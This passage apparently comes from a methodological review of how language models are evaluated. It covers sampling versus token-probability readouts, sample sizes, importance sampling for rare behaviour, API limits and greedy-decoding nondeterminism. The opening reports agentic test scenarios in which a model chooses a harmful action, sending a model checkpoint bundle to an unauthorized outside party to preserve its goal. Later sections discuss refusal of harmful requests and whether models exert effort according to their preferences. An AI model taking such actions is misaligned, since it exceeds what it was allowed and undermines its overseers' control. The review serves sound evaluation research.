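| Scenario, sentence | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario, tool call | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mailbox, harmful action named | 10 of 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Mailbox, messages already open | 7 of 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Mailbox, messages closed | 1 of 20 | 5 | 14 |

Sampling error can't explain the jump from below 0.1% to ten out of ten, since the exact 95% interval for ten hits in ten draws starts at 69%. The difference between sampled and deterministic readouts is also unlikely to explain it. In the scenario with lettered options, the refusal letter was the most probable token for all ten versions of the prompt, so sampled replies would almost certainly have been refusals too.

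The remaining possible explanation is the question itself. The lettered version calls the action a transfer to "an unauthorized outside party" and lists refusal right beside it. When the model describes its own action, it writes that it will send the "Orion checkpoint bundle" to an accreditation panel. The scenario does say that no outside reviewer may receive the file, but the model has to connect this fact to its plan. The model may refuse in the lettered version because the harm is named there, but the researchers didn't test that separately.

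The scenario also changes forced-choice answers when the readout stays the same. On average, its effect on the logit margin follows

$$d_{\text{scenario}} \approx -7.53 + 1.10\,d_{\text{short}}$$

where a positive margin favours the harm. A conflict therefore needs a margin of about 6.8 in the short prompt, or a 99.9% probability of the harmful label, to become an even choice in the scenario. The order of the conflicts changes less, with a rank correlation of 0.69. An evaluator could use the short prompt to decide which conflicts to test first, but it would be a poor way to forecast their rates.

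The comparison between sentences and tool calls may also be confounded. The tool prompts additionally include the addresses and file names the model needs and a technical note on how a "target-harm attempt" counts. Any of these could have contributed to the 26-point increase.

### When the agent has to find the facts

The mailbox runs most closely resemble an agent at work. Each mailbox holds eight messages. Most contain the facts that create the conflict, one or two describe a harmless task, and the rest are routine notices. In the easiest version, the messages are open and a note identifies the harmful action as the only way to preserve the goal. Another version removes the note. In the hardest version, the messages are closed and the model has to open them with its mail tools.

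In the hardest version, the model refused in 13% of runs and reached no resolution in 84%, so an evaluator who published only the 2.8% rate might mislead readers into thinking that the model nearly always refuses. In one unresolved run on the model-weights conflict, the agent listed its inbox, opened a message about where to send documentation checks, and closed the task as needing no action. Only 15 of the 1,880 runs reached the limit of 16 tool calls, so the agent was rarely cut off while still searching.

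If developers replaced the model with a more capable agent that found the facts and resolved 77% of runs, as in the easiest version, the harmful rate would rise to 13.5% even if the harmful share stayed at 17.6%. The new model would look almost five times as dangerous, though it would be no more inclined to choose the harm over refusal. Users would still face more harmful actions, so the evaluator needs to report the total rate as well as its two factors.

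The resolution rate falls by a factor of 3.7 from the open to the closed mailbox, and the harmful share falls by a factor of 2.5. The drop in the harmful share is less certain. With the mailbox closed, 25 of the 94 conflicts have no resolved runs, so they don't contribute to the share. When the researchers allowed for a different selection of goals and harms, the 95% interval for the change in the share ran from a fall of 51 percentage points to a rise of one.

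A language model also labelled the outcomes, and one of the researchers checked 30 of its labels. The two agreed on all ten runs with closed messages but on only six of the ten with open messages and no note. In three of the disagreements across all 30 runs, the labelling model counted a polite request as a threat. The 25.4% rate for open messages is therefore probably the least reliable of the three mailbox figures.

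### Predictions before and after an explanation

Asking a model to explain its answer before giving it can also change the answer. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, measured this on models that predict what real shoppers will do, such as whether they will redeem a coupon. The researchers work at the company Amity Group's laboratory, and two of their four datasets are public.

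In one condition, the model had to answer YES or NO immediately, and the researchers read the rescaled probability of YES at the first token. In the other, the model first wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before they read the same probability. They scored both conditions by AUC, the probability that a customer who acted gets a higher score than one who didn't, with ties counting half. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

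The immediate answers ranked customers better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, by up to 14.5 points. Two of the 13 aren't really comparisons of these readouts. GPT-5.5, a commercial model, exposed no token probabilities, so it wrote a number either before or after its explanation. In a task about discontinued products, another model's written answers put all 380 customers in the same class, so there was no ranking to compare. Without these two, the immediate answers ranked customers better in 10 of 11 combinations. The researchers' significance test ($p \approx 0.003$) also treats the 13 results as independent, although many of them share a model or a set of customers.

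The size of the difference depends on the model's training. Immediate answers from the untuned Qwen3.5-27B scored between 2.2 points lower and 3.9 points higher than its answers after reasoning. After training on customer decisions with written rationales, the immediate answers scored 9.3 to 13.7 points higher. The smaller differences are probably more representative of general-purpose models.

The condition with reasoning is a hybrid readout, but it apparently uses only one reasoning trace per customer. Kraisingkorn and colleagues report about 9,000 rationales for 8,954 predictions in the four combinations they analysed in detail. A single trace adds a lot of noise here, because the reasoning usually determines the answer. For one model, 87% of the probabilities after reasoning were below 2% or above 98%.

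This noise can make a ranking less accurate. Suppose the model would say yes in 70% of its completions for one customer and 30% for another, and only the first customer acts. Ranking the customers by these rates gives the right order. But if every rationale leads to a firm yes or no, sampling one rationale per customer gives the right order 49% of the time, a tie 42% of the time and the wrong order 9% of the time, so the AUC is 70% instead of 100%. With three rationales per customer, the AUC rises to 84%, which recovers 46% of the loss.

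In the actual experiment, three samples recovered only 28% of the gap. Noise therefore probably explains only part of the difference, and what the model writes seems to matter too. Inserting an empty or neutral reasoning block left the ranking almost unchanged. For the model trained on rationales, predictions for grocery coupons followed each customer's past redemption rate much less closely after reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.72 without reasoning. Noise would also lower that correlation, but only 17% of the rationales mentioned the past rate, even though it was the best predictor.

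As with the simulated surveys, these scores measure the match to real people, not to the model's own answer distribution. Of the customers, 20% redeemed their coupons. One model's average probability of YES was 76% when it answered immediately and 21% when it reasoned first, although the immediate probabilities ranked the customers slightly better.

Reasoning seems to change refusals less often. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave harmful and harmless requests to four open models and drew 32 replies per request with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome, refusal or compliance, was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. An evaluator who switched reasoning off would get the wrong majority outcome for up to 30% of requests. The refusal rate could change even where the majority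 outcome stays the same.

Ri and colleagues also found that the outcome is largely settled early in the reasoning. When they stopped the reasoning after a fifth of its length and drew eight final replies, the replies nearly always agreed. A simple classifier could predict refusal from the network's internal state at the first reasoning token, with an AUC of 84% to 95% within each type of request. Predictions from the text of that token were little better than chance. An evaluator with access to the network could use such a classifier as a deterministic readout, but would first need many complete replies to train it.

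### Preferences and effort

Forced choices can be consistent with one another. Jaipersaud and Creager had their model compare goals with other goals and harms with other harms, and used the answers to place each on a scale. A simple formula based on these positions explained 56% of the variation in the logit margins of conflicts that weren't used to fit it. This consistency doesn't by itself show that forced choices reflect preferences that guide a model's behaviour in general.

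In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested that idea on seven models. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility score to each outcome. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

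Three language models judged which text in each pair was better, without seeing the promised outcome. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Texts written with an added instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the tasks did leave room for improvement.

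This is a question gap, because "Which outcome do you prefer?" and "write the best essay you can" are different requests, and a more precise readout of the choices wouldn't have predicted the quality of the essays. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would act on a preference when its action directly brings about the outcome, as in the mailbox. The models might also have recognised the competition as a test and ignored the offer. In *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the study, Ackerman doubts that these models were sophisticated enough for this to be a problem.

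The forced-choice format may cause part of such a mismatch. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that binary prompts mix a model's real preferences with effects of the format. A model with no preference between two outcomes still has to name one.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how far models' preferences carry over to other tasks. Five commercial models compared 72 entities to which a user might donate. The researchers sampled every response at temperature 1, so a difference between token probabilities and sampling can't explain their results. When they asked which of two entities the user should donate to, the resulting rankings almost matched the preference rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. That question is nearly a rewording of the preference question.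 The researchers retried each query up to 100 times until the model gave a valid answer, so these correlations leave out refusals.

In separate runs that counted refusals, the models refused more often when the choice involved entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The link was weaker still when the models answered questions about a text and each correct answer earned money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference on performance in longer tasks that required tools.

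## Studies that sample the same prompt many times

Some researchers have tested how many completions are enough. They draw a large pool of completions for each prompt, then check how large a smaller sample must be to give the same result as the pool.

### Naming the usual label

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A seed fixes the random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new completion. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses.

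For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen treated the most common of the 20 labels as the correct one. He then drew smaller samples from the same 20 responses and counted how often their most common label matched it. The labels matched for 92.5% of requests with one completion, 95.1% with three and 97.8% with ten. He recommends at least three completions per request, and ten or more for decisions about deployment.

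The figure for one completion is simply the average share of the pool that has the majority label. If 15 of the 20 responses are refusals, one response picked at random is a refusal 75% of the time. The average is high mainly because all 20 responses had the same label for 68% of requests, where a sample of any size must match. Subtracting those requests gives a less comfortable picture:

| Completions | Match, all requests | Match, requests whose label varies | Prediction for a 77–23 split |
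|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 85% | 86% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 88% | 91% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 93% | 96% |

The last column uses binomial probabilities and assumes that every varying request splits 77 to 23 between two labels, with ties counting half. Larsen's samples improve more slowly than that, as expected in theory for a mixture of requests with different splits. A few extra completions are usually enough to identify the majority label in a 90–10 split but barely help with a 55–45 split.

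The pool of 20 is also a weak reference because the smaller samples are drawn from it. A sample of all 20 matches it 100% of the time by construction, and the overlap also raises agreement for smaller samples. For a request with 12 refusals and 8 compliant responses, fifteen responses drawn from the pool have a refusal majority 95% of the time, but fifteen new completions from a model that refuses 60% of the time would have one only 79% of the time. At three completions the overlap adds less than one percentage point, so it doesn't explain the 95.1%.

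A more serious problem is that a small pool can have the wrong majority. If a model's true split is 55 to 45, the less likely label leads in 25% of pools of 20, and the two labels tie in another 16%. The 20 responses also aren't fully independent. At temperature 0, Llama wrote identical text with all five seeds for 73% of requests, so one greedy completion makes up a quarter of the pool in those cases.

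Larsen also repeated the test at each temperature separately, with the five seeds as the reference. One completion matched the majority for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The majority of three completions matched for 94.8% at temperature 1, but this test is easy because the three come from the same five completions as the reference. If the five labels split four to one, any three of them will have the same majority as the five. Three new completions from a model with an 80–20 split would match the model's majority label only 90% of the time. The 98.7% at temperature 0 shows that greedy decoding is nearly repeatable, but not that the greedy label is the one most users would get at a higher temperature.

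### Why three completions don't give a rate

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time and refuses otherwise. If we sample three completions, the majority will match the model's usual response, refusal, 90% of the time. But 51% of such samples contain no compliant responses and 38% contain one, so the estimated compliance rate is usually 0% or 33%, and it can never be 20%. After three refusals, the exact 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate runs from 0% to 71%.

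Even the full pool would be a poor reference for rates, because the standard error with 20 independent completions is 9 percentage points at a true rate of 20%. Larsen's pool also mixes four temperatures, so its percentages don't describe the model at any one of them. His matching test supports using three completions to identify the usual label for most requests, but it doesn't measure the error in a rate.

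The distinction affects his estimate of how easily a user could get a harmful answer by asking again. Among the 454 combinations of request and model with at least one compliant response, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two. These are only 13% of all combinations, and those with rare compliance are less likely to be included. A request with a 1% compliance rate has an 82% chance of producing no compliant response in 20 tries, which would exclude it from the calculation. The median of two therefore describes requests that the model often complies with.

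Sampling more completions wouldn't correct labelling errors. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku each labelled the same 35,005 responses from two of the models. Llama labelled 5.6% as compliance, and Claude labelled 8.3%. In another check, Claude gave mixed labels to identical greedy responses for 9 of 154 requests. It ran at the service's default temperature of 1, which added random variation to its labels.

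### Matching a whole distribution

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, tested how well smaller samples match a whole set of percentages. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at temperature 2, to name the best music album ever without explaining its choice. In a second condition, the user first said they didn't like Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*, the model's usual answer. Over 300 runs each, the plain question produced two different albums and the second condition produced eleven.

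For each sample size, the researchers drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the 300 answers, putting each answer back after drawing it, and measured the total variation distance between each sample and the full set. The distance shrank as the samples grew, but samples from the condition with eleven albums varied more at every size.

Theory predicts this difference. In an experiment with 50 runs per condition, answers to the plain question split 82% to 18%. After the user's complaint, *Abbey Road* had 60% of the answers, the next album had 22%, and five others shared the remaining 18%. If those shares are the true distributions and the five albums are equally likely, the average distance between a sample of 50 and the true distribution is about 0.04 for the plain question and 0.10 after the complaint. The second condition would need five or six times as many completions for the same accuracy.

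Sampling with replacement avoids the automatic match in Larsen's test, since a bootstrap sample of 300 answers usually differs from the original 300. But the software draws independently from a known distribution, as the theory assumes, so the result illustrates the formula without testing whether the commercial service's replies behave like independent draws. Generating 300 new replies from the service would test that.

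The bootstrap also can't produce an album that is missing from the original 300 runs. An answer with a true probability of 0.5% has a 22% chance of never appearing in a sample of that size. In the second condition, 50 runs produced 7 different albums and 300 runs produced 11, so 50 runs were not enough to find them all.

Entropy rose too, from 1.74 to 1.85 bits. The bias formula for entropy predicts a rise of about 0.12 bits if there are eleven possible answers, close to the observed 0.11. Some of that agreement is luck, because chance typically moves an entropy estimate from 50 such answers by about 0.2 bits. Garcia-Lorite and Merino correctly point out that the extra albums have little effect on entropy because each has a low probability. But an evaluator who cares about a particular rare answer still can't ignore them.

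The number of completions needed to estimate a distribution also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. In one test, the researchers asked a model for an album and a reason in 20 words. All 50 completions were worded differently, but they named only five albums, so a sample of that size is useful only for estimating how often the model names each album.

### Behaviour as rare as one in 100,000

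A pool of 300 responses is far too small to study behaviour that appears once in 100,000. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 user prompts, one billion in total, and searched every response for seven features, such as a profane word or a Chinese character, as proxies for broader kinds of unwanted behaviour.

Such a pool is practical only because the experiment is so simple. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has under one billion parameters, and the researchers switched off its reasoning and limited responses to 50 tokens. They used text patterns instead of a judge to identify hits, because a judge's false positives could outnumber the rare real hits.

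Of the 140 combinations of prompt and feature, 108 appeared at least 500 times. The relative standard error of a rare rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of appearances, so 500 appearances give 4.5%, consistent with the 5% limit that Xun and colleagues report. If a feature appears in one in 100,000 completions, about 300,000 completions give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but estimating its rate with a relative standard error of 5% takes 40 million. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 completions per prompt, and a sample of that size would not contain the feature 90% of the time.

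The pool can be used to check methods that use less compute against known rates. However, its results apply only to its short responses. A model might behave normally for 50 tokens and do something harmful later, and a billion truncated responses would never show it.

Tests of ability have a related problem, where the rare event is a correct solution. Schaeffer and colleagues had models attempt 128 grade-school math problems and 128 harder competition problems at temperature 1. They needed over 10,000 attempts per problem to estimate, with their unbiased formula, the chance of at least one success in up to 10,000 attempts.

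Even with that many attempts, an estimate can depend on a single completion. If one of 20,000 attempts succeeds, the formula gives a 50% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts. If that attempt had failed, the estimate would be 0%. Averaging over 128 problems reduces this noise in the overall score but doesn't make the estimate for any one problem reliable.

The number of attempts also changed the trend across models. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted curves to the Pythia models, an open family with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For the grade-school problems, the single-attempt curve levels off at a success rate of about 14%, however much computation goes into training. With 100 attempts, that ceiling almost disappears. These are extrapolations from one model family, but they show that a forecast based on single completions can't be assumed to hold for a system that keeps the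 best of many.

### What exact probabilities can add

An evaluator who can read token probabilities doesn't have to wait for rare behaviour to appear by itself. The evaluator can use a second sampler that produces the behaviour often, for example the same model with a system prompt that encourages it. The second sampler's own rate says nothing about the original model, but the evaluator can correct for the difference. If $p(y)$ is the probability of completion $y$ under the original model and $q(y)$ is its probability under the second sampler, the estimated rate is

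$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $h(y)$ is 1 if the completion shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling. A completion that the second sampler produces 10,000 times as often as the original model counts for one ten-thousandth of a hit. The method still uses random draws, but exact probabilities turn draws from the wrong distribution into an estimate for the right one.

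Using a second sampler that produces a rare behaviour more often can require far fewer completions. For example, a behaviour might have a true rate of one in 100,000 in the original model but appear in half of the second sampler's completions. If the second sampler produces the different forms of the behaviour in the same proportions as the original model, 100 completions give a relative standard error of 10%, while ordinary sampling would need about 10 million to achieve the same error. This is the ideal case, and it leaves out the work of building the second sampler.

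A mismatch between the samplers can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose 60% of the original model's hits contain a profane word in English and 40% contain one in another language. If the second sampler produces profanity only in English, the estimate approaches 0.6 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Every completion looks like a valid hit, so nothing in the sample reveals the error. If the second sampler very rarely produces profanity in the other language, most estimates are still too low, but an occasional one is far too high because each of those rare completions has a very large weight.

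For this reason, Xun and colleagues compare the second sampler's hits with the original model's. They check whether the sampler covers the common forms of the behaviour and whether it overproduces unlikely ones. To count as a success, a sampler must show the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses.

None of the methods tested was accurate with few model runs. Methods that only changed the system prompt or adjusted the model's internal activity improved little after about 100,000 runs. Training the model on real examples of the behaviour matched them at about one million runs and continued to improve. But if the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 completions, a million ordinary completions contain only about ten examples to train on, so the most accurate method still requires much of the sampling it is meant to replace.

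These results limit how much evaluators can expect from importance sampling today, but they don't rule it out. A second sampler that reproduces the hits imperfectly may still estimate a rate within a factor of two. Xun and colleagues mainly tested how faithful the samplers are, and they gave each method only a yes-or-no label for each response. Other methods may work better where a score can indicate that a response is close to the behaviour.

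Schaeffer and colleagues used exact probabilities differently, computing the average probability that a model would reproduce the written reference solutions to mathematics problems word for word. This probability must be far below the model's success rate, because a correct solution can be written in many other ways. They therefore fitted a curve relating the probability of the reference solutions to the sampled success rate.

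They then used models trained with less compute to predict the success rate of the one trained with the most. The curve was about as accurate as curves based on training compute, slightly better for few attempts and slightly worse for many. On the grade-school problems, its parameters stayed nearly the same even when they fitted it to models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute. On the competition problems, its exponent was stable only over a factor of about 100 in compute. A deterministic readout can thus help forecast a sampled success rate, although the two differ and evaluators first need many sampled completions to fit the curve.

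### Sampling some prompts more than others

Longjohn and colleagues tested how many completions they could save by using the remaining uncertainty to choose which prompt to sample next. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano answered 80 open-ended prompts, and a third model judged which answer was better. The aim was to find out on how many prompts GPT-4o-mini would win at least 75% of the time.

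With this adaptive method, the estimate was fairly stable after 2,800 comparisons, an average of 35 per prompt. When the researchers instead went through all the prompts in turn, the estimate was still changing after 4,000. The adaptive method needed at least 30% fewer comparisons to reach a stable estimate.

The saving makes sense because prompts differ in how much evidence they need. If GPT-4o-mini wins 19 of 20 comparisons on one prompt, the probability that its true rate is above 75% is 98%, starting from a uniform prior. If its true rate on another prompt is 70%, it takes about 340 comparisons for the gap to the 75% threshold to equal two standard errors. Sampling both prompts equally would waste comparisons on the first. The researchers simulated 1,000 runs by drawing from one stored set of results for each prompt, so a new set might give a somewhat different saving.

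In a second experiment, the adaptive method had no clear advantage. GPT-4o-mini was given 100 harmful requests, and the aim was to count those it refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused nearly all of them almost every time. With the study's prior, ten refusals in ten completions give a 69% probability that the true refusal rate is above 95%, and 50 in 50 give 98%. The method couldn't save much because almost every request needed a similar number of extra completions.

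The same experiments compare sampled answers with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding produced refusals to 98 of the 100 harmful requests. With 50 sampled completions per request, the most probable number of requests with a refusal rate above 95% was 94. On the open-ended prompts, GPT-4o-mini won 41 of 80 greedy comparisons, or 51%, and its average win rate under sampling was between 51% and 53%. Only sampling could show that GPT-4o-mini wins at least 75% of the time on about 23 of the prompts.

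### Changing the model, temperature or prompt

A larger pool of completions gives a more precise estimate for the setting it came from, but doesn't help predict results in other settings. Larsen tested sample sizes only on Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 1, five completions gave more than one label for 23.6% of requests to that model but only 12.6% of requests to Gemma 3 12B. So the number of completions that works for one model may be too small or unnecessarily large for another.

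Temperature also affects the models differently. For Llama, the share of requests with more than one label rose steadily from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. For Qwen 3 8B, it rose from 12.0% to 17.6% between temperatures 0 and 0.3, then stayed almost the same up to temperature 1.

The topic of a request can affect how consistent responses are even more than the model does. In Larsen's analysis, the most common label covered 99% of responses to requests about self-harm but only 57% of responses to requests about copyrighted material. Three completions per request would be plenty for the self-harm requests but far too few for the copyright requests. An average over a test set therefore depends on its mix of topics.

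Small changes in how the user supplies information can have a similar effect. Garcia-Lorite and Merino told Gemini that the user was Nigerian, asked for the best album in a separate message, and got several different albums across runs. When they put the same information and question into one message, or supplied the information in a file, all 300 runs gave the same album. They would not have discovered this by drawing thousands more completions with separate messages, which would only have made the percentage for each album more precise.

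## What deployed systems allow and what published evaluations do

Importance sampling and the hybrid readout require token probabilities, and comparing results across temperatures requires control of the temperature setting. Evaluators who run an open model on their own hardware have both, but those who test the leading commercial models of late 2026 often have neither.

### What the interfaces return

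In its guide for developers, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company ties both features to reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. At any effort other than "none", developers have to remove temperature, top-p and token probabilities from their requests. Two of the five models in the guide don't offer "none":

| Model | Reasoning can be off | Custom temperature and token probabilities |
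|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | no | never |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | never |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | yes | only with reasoning off |

These rules can change with each release. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, from 17 November, so evaluators should check the guide for the exact model they are testing.

For the three models in the last row, token probabilities therefore describe only answers given without reasoning, and the rule blocks the hybrid readout. An evaluator could switch reasoning off, ask the model to reason in its visible reply, and read the label probabilities at the end, but that would test the model with a different prompt and in a different mode from the ones most users of a reasoning model get.

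Even where the rules allow token probabilities, requests for them can fail. OpenAI's interface accepts requests for up to 20 alternatives at each position. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several older models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when developers requested more than one. GPT-5.4 later worked with 20, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed.

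Anthropic has removed the sampling controls from some of its models. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7 in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and for Claude Sonnet 5 in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Users can still adjust reasoning on Claude Opus 5, but according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request that disables it fails at the two highest effort settings.

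A request that still includes a temperature succeeds through OpenRouter, but the setting has no effect. Through Amazon's Bedrock service, such requests failed for users of the code editor Cursor, as the company confirmed in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. The error is safer, because an evaluator who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter may publish one random draw per question as a deterministic result.

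An evaluator can check whether a system ignores the temperature setting by asking it for a random animal ten times at temperature 0. If the answers include several different animals, the setting probably had no effect. Ten identical answers would occur by chance at most 0.2% of the time if no animal has more than a 50% chance at the default temperature.

Evaluators may not know which top-p value a service applies, either. A developer in the OpenAI thread suspects that the service ignores custom values for some models and always uses 0.98, the only value it previously accepted. If so, an answer that the model would otherwise begin with 1% of the time might never appear, however many completions the evaluator draws.

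When a model has no temperature control and no token probabilities, an evaluator can't use greedy decoding or the first-token readout, but can still count completions or ask the model to state percentages. Counting has the advantage of describing the answers users get from the same prompt and reasoning effort, because they can't change the service's fixed settings either.

Some applications don't use free text. In October OpenAI released a Decisions API, which turns text and images into typed answers and takes up to 400 questions per request. Evaluations of applications built on it should use that interface, since the same model could give answers with different frequencies in free text.

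### A label missing from the list

When a service returns only the most probable tokens, a permitted answer may be missing from the list. Its probability is still above zero, but it can't exceed the smallest probability on the list or the total probability of the tokens left out.

Suppose a service returns five tokens for the employer question: "Yes" at 0.55, "It" at 0.20, "I" at 0.12, "The" at 0.06 and "That" at 0.04. These add up to 0.97, so "No" has a probability of at most 0.03. An evaluator who treats "No" as zero and rescales the two answers to sum to 100% gets 100% "Yes". If "No" were at its upper limit, "Yes" would get 95%. The difference hardly matters for identifying the more common answer, but it matters a lot if "No" is a harmful choice and the evaluator wants to know whether its rate is nearer 0.1% or 3%.

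Shorter lists of returned tokens leave much more uncertainty. If the service returns only "Yes" at 0.55, then "No" could have any probability up to 0.45, and the rescaled share of yes could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. Even the maximum of 20 tokens is too few for some questions. If a question permits 31 different numbers as answers, the list always omits at least 11 of them.

Spelling variants use up places on the list. In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer had GPT-4.1 score a text from 1 to 10. The list contained "8", " eight", " Eight", " eighth" and the word for eight in several other languages.

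The listed probabilities didn't match the model's answers. The model almost always gave a score of 8, but "7" was listed at about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and "8" at about $10^{-11}$. Rescaling those two to sum to 1 would give 7 a probability of 99.9%. Another developer suggested that the list came from the wrong position, probably the space before the number.

An evaluator can measure label probabilities without a list of alternative tokens if the system returns the probability of the token it produced. In the tests on GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, one form of the request returned only that probability. The evaluator can repeat the prompt until each label has appeared once, which gives the first-token probability of each. If A has a probability of 0.70 and B has 0.25, B takes four requests on average to appear, and the two values sum to a label mass of 0.95. Counting sampled answers would take far more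 completions for the same precision. A label with a probability of 1% takes about 100 requests on average to appear, and the evaluator still needs to know what temperature the reported probabilities reflect.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't always repeat

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet the same prompt can produce different texts, as it did in Larsen's tests. The cause is rounding.

Computers store a network's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 at each step and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

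Every logit comes from a long chain of such sums, many of them over thousands of numbers. To save time, a graphics processor splits a sum into parts, computes them in parallel and combines the results. The software may split a sum differently depending on how many requests the server is processing in one batch. That number depends on how many other people are using the service, so one user's request can change the last digits of another user's logits.

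Hydari and Iqbal also list numerical precision, updated model versions and routing as causes. Routing matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network and may use different parts under heavy load. A fixed seed doesn't help, because it only repeats the random draws, and these causes change the probabilities.

Most of these changes have no visible effect. If the score for "Yes" is 1.15 higher than the score for "No", a shift of 0.01 leaves "Yes" in front. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, the same shift can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks a different token, and because the network computes every later score from the changed text, the rest of the reply can diverge further.

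In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, which began Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

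Under greedy decoding, the share of runs that produce "Queens" depends on how often the server's rounding puts that token first, so a token with a probability of 51% could appear in nearly every run. The 99.2% is therefore not the model's probability of writing "Queens", and repeating a prompt at temperature 0 doesn't estimate the answer distribution at any other temperature.

Longer replies are more likely to diverge between runs. If rounding flips one token in every 1,000, a 50-token reply repeats exactly about 95% of the time, a 1,000-token reply about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token reasoning trace almost never. This flip rate is only an illustration, since the actual rate depends on the model, the hardware and the text.

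### How far the probabilities move

Token probabilities change too, but by much less than a greedy answer can. Many models compute in bfloat16, a format in which numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. If two labels have tied logits in that range and one logit rises by a single step, that label's share of their combined probability rises from 50% to 53.1%, while greedy decoding could switch completely from one answer to the other.

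The forum thread on GPT-4.1 appears to show such steps. Asked whether a cashew apple is a berry, GPT-4o gave "no" a probability of 67.917% and "yes" 32.082%, a logit margin of 0.750. GPT-4.1 gave 90.465% and 9.535%, a margin of 2.250. Both margins are whole multiples of 0.125, which suggests that the service rounds its scores to multiples of that size, although two examples can't establish this. If it does, the smallest possible change from GPT-4o's margin would move "no" to 65.1% or 70.6%.

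A published figure of 67.917% is then far less precise than it looks. Evaluators can measure the variation by requesting the same token probabilities several times at different hours and reporting the range. For rare behaviour, the relative change is about the same but the absolute change is tiny, since one step up takes a label from 1% to only 1.13%.

Rounding matters less for sampled readouts. If it moves the probability of "Yes" from 64.0% to 64.3%, the expected frequency changes by 0.3 points, while the standard error with 100 completions is 4.8 points. An evaluator who samples at temperature 1 can usually ignore rounding. Changes in a prompt's wording are a bigger concern. When the developer who posted the cashew example rearranged the formatting of the instructions, the reported probability of the chosen answer was 99.8%.

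### What repeatability costs

Evaluators who run a model themselves can remove the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant parts of the program to do this, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

The change slowed the model down. In a speed test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. A faster method for one part of the computation cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the standard run. The slowdown could differ for other models and hardware.

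Processing requests one at a time also keeps the batch size constant, but leaves most of the processor idle. Customers of a commercial service can't do either. Hydari and Iqbal note that these customers don't control the numerical routines or the batches, and that a tool-using agent's output would vary anyway if a web page or database changed between runs.

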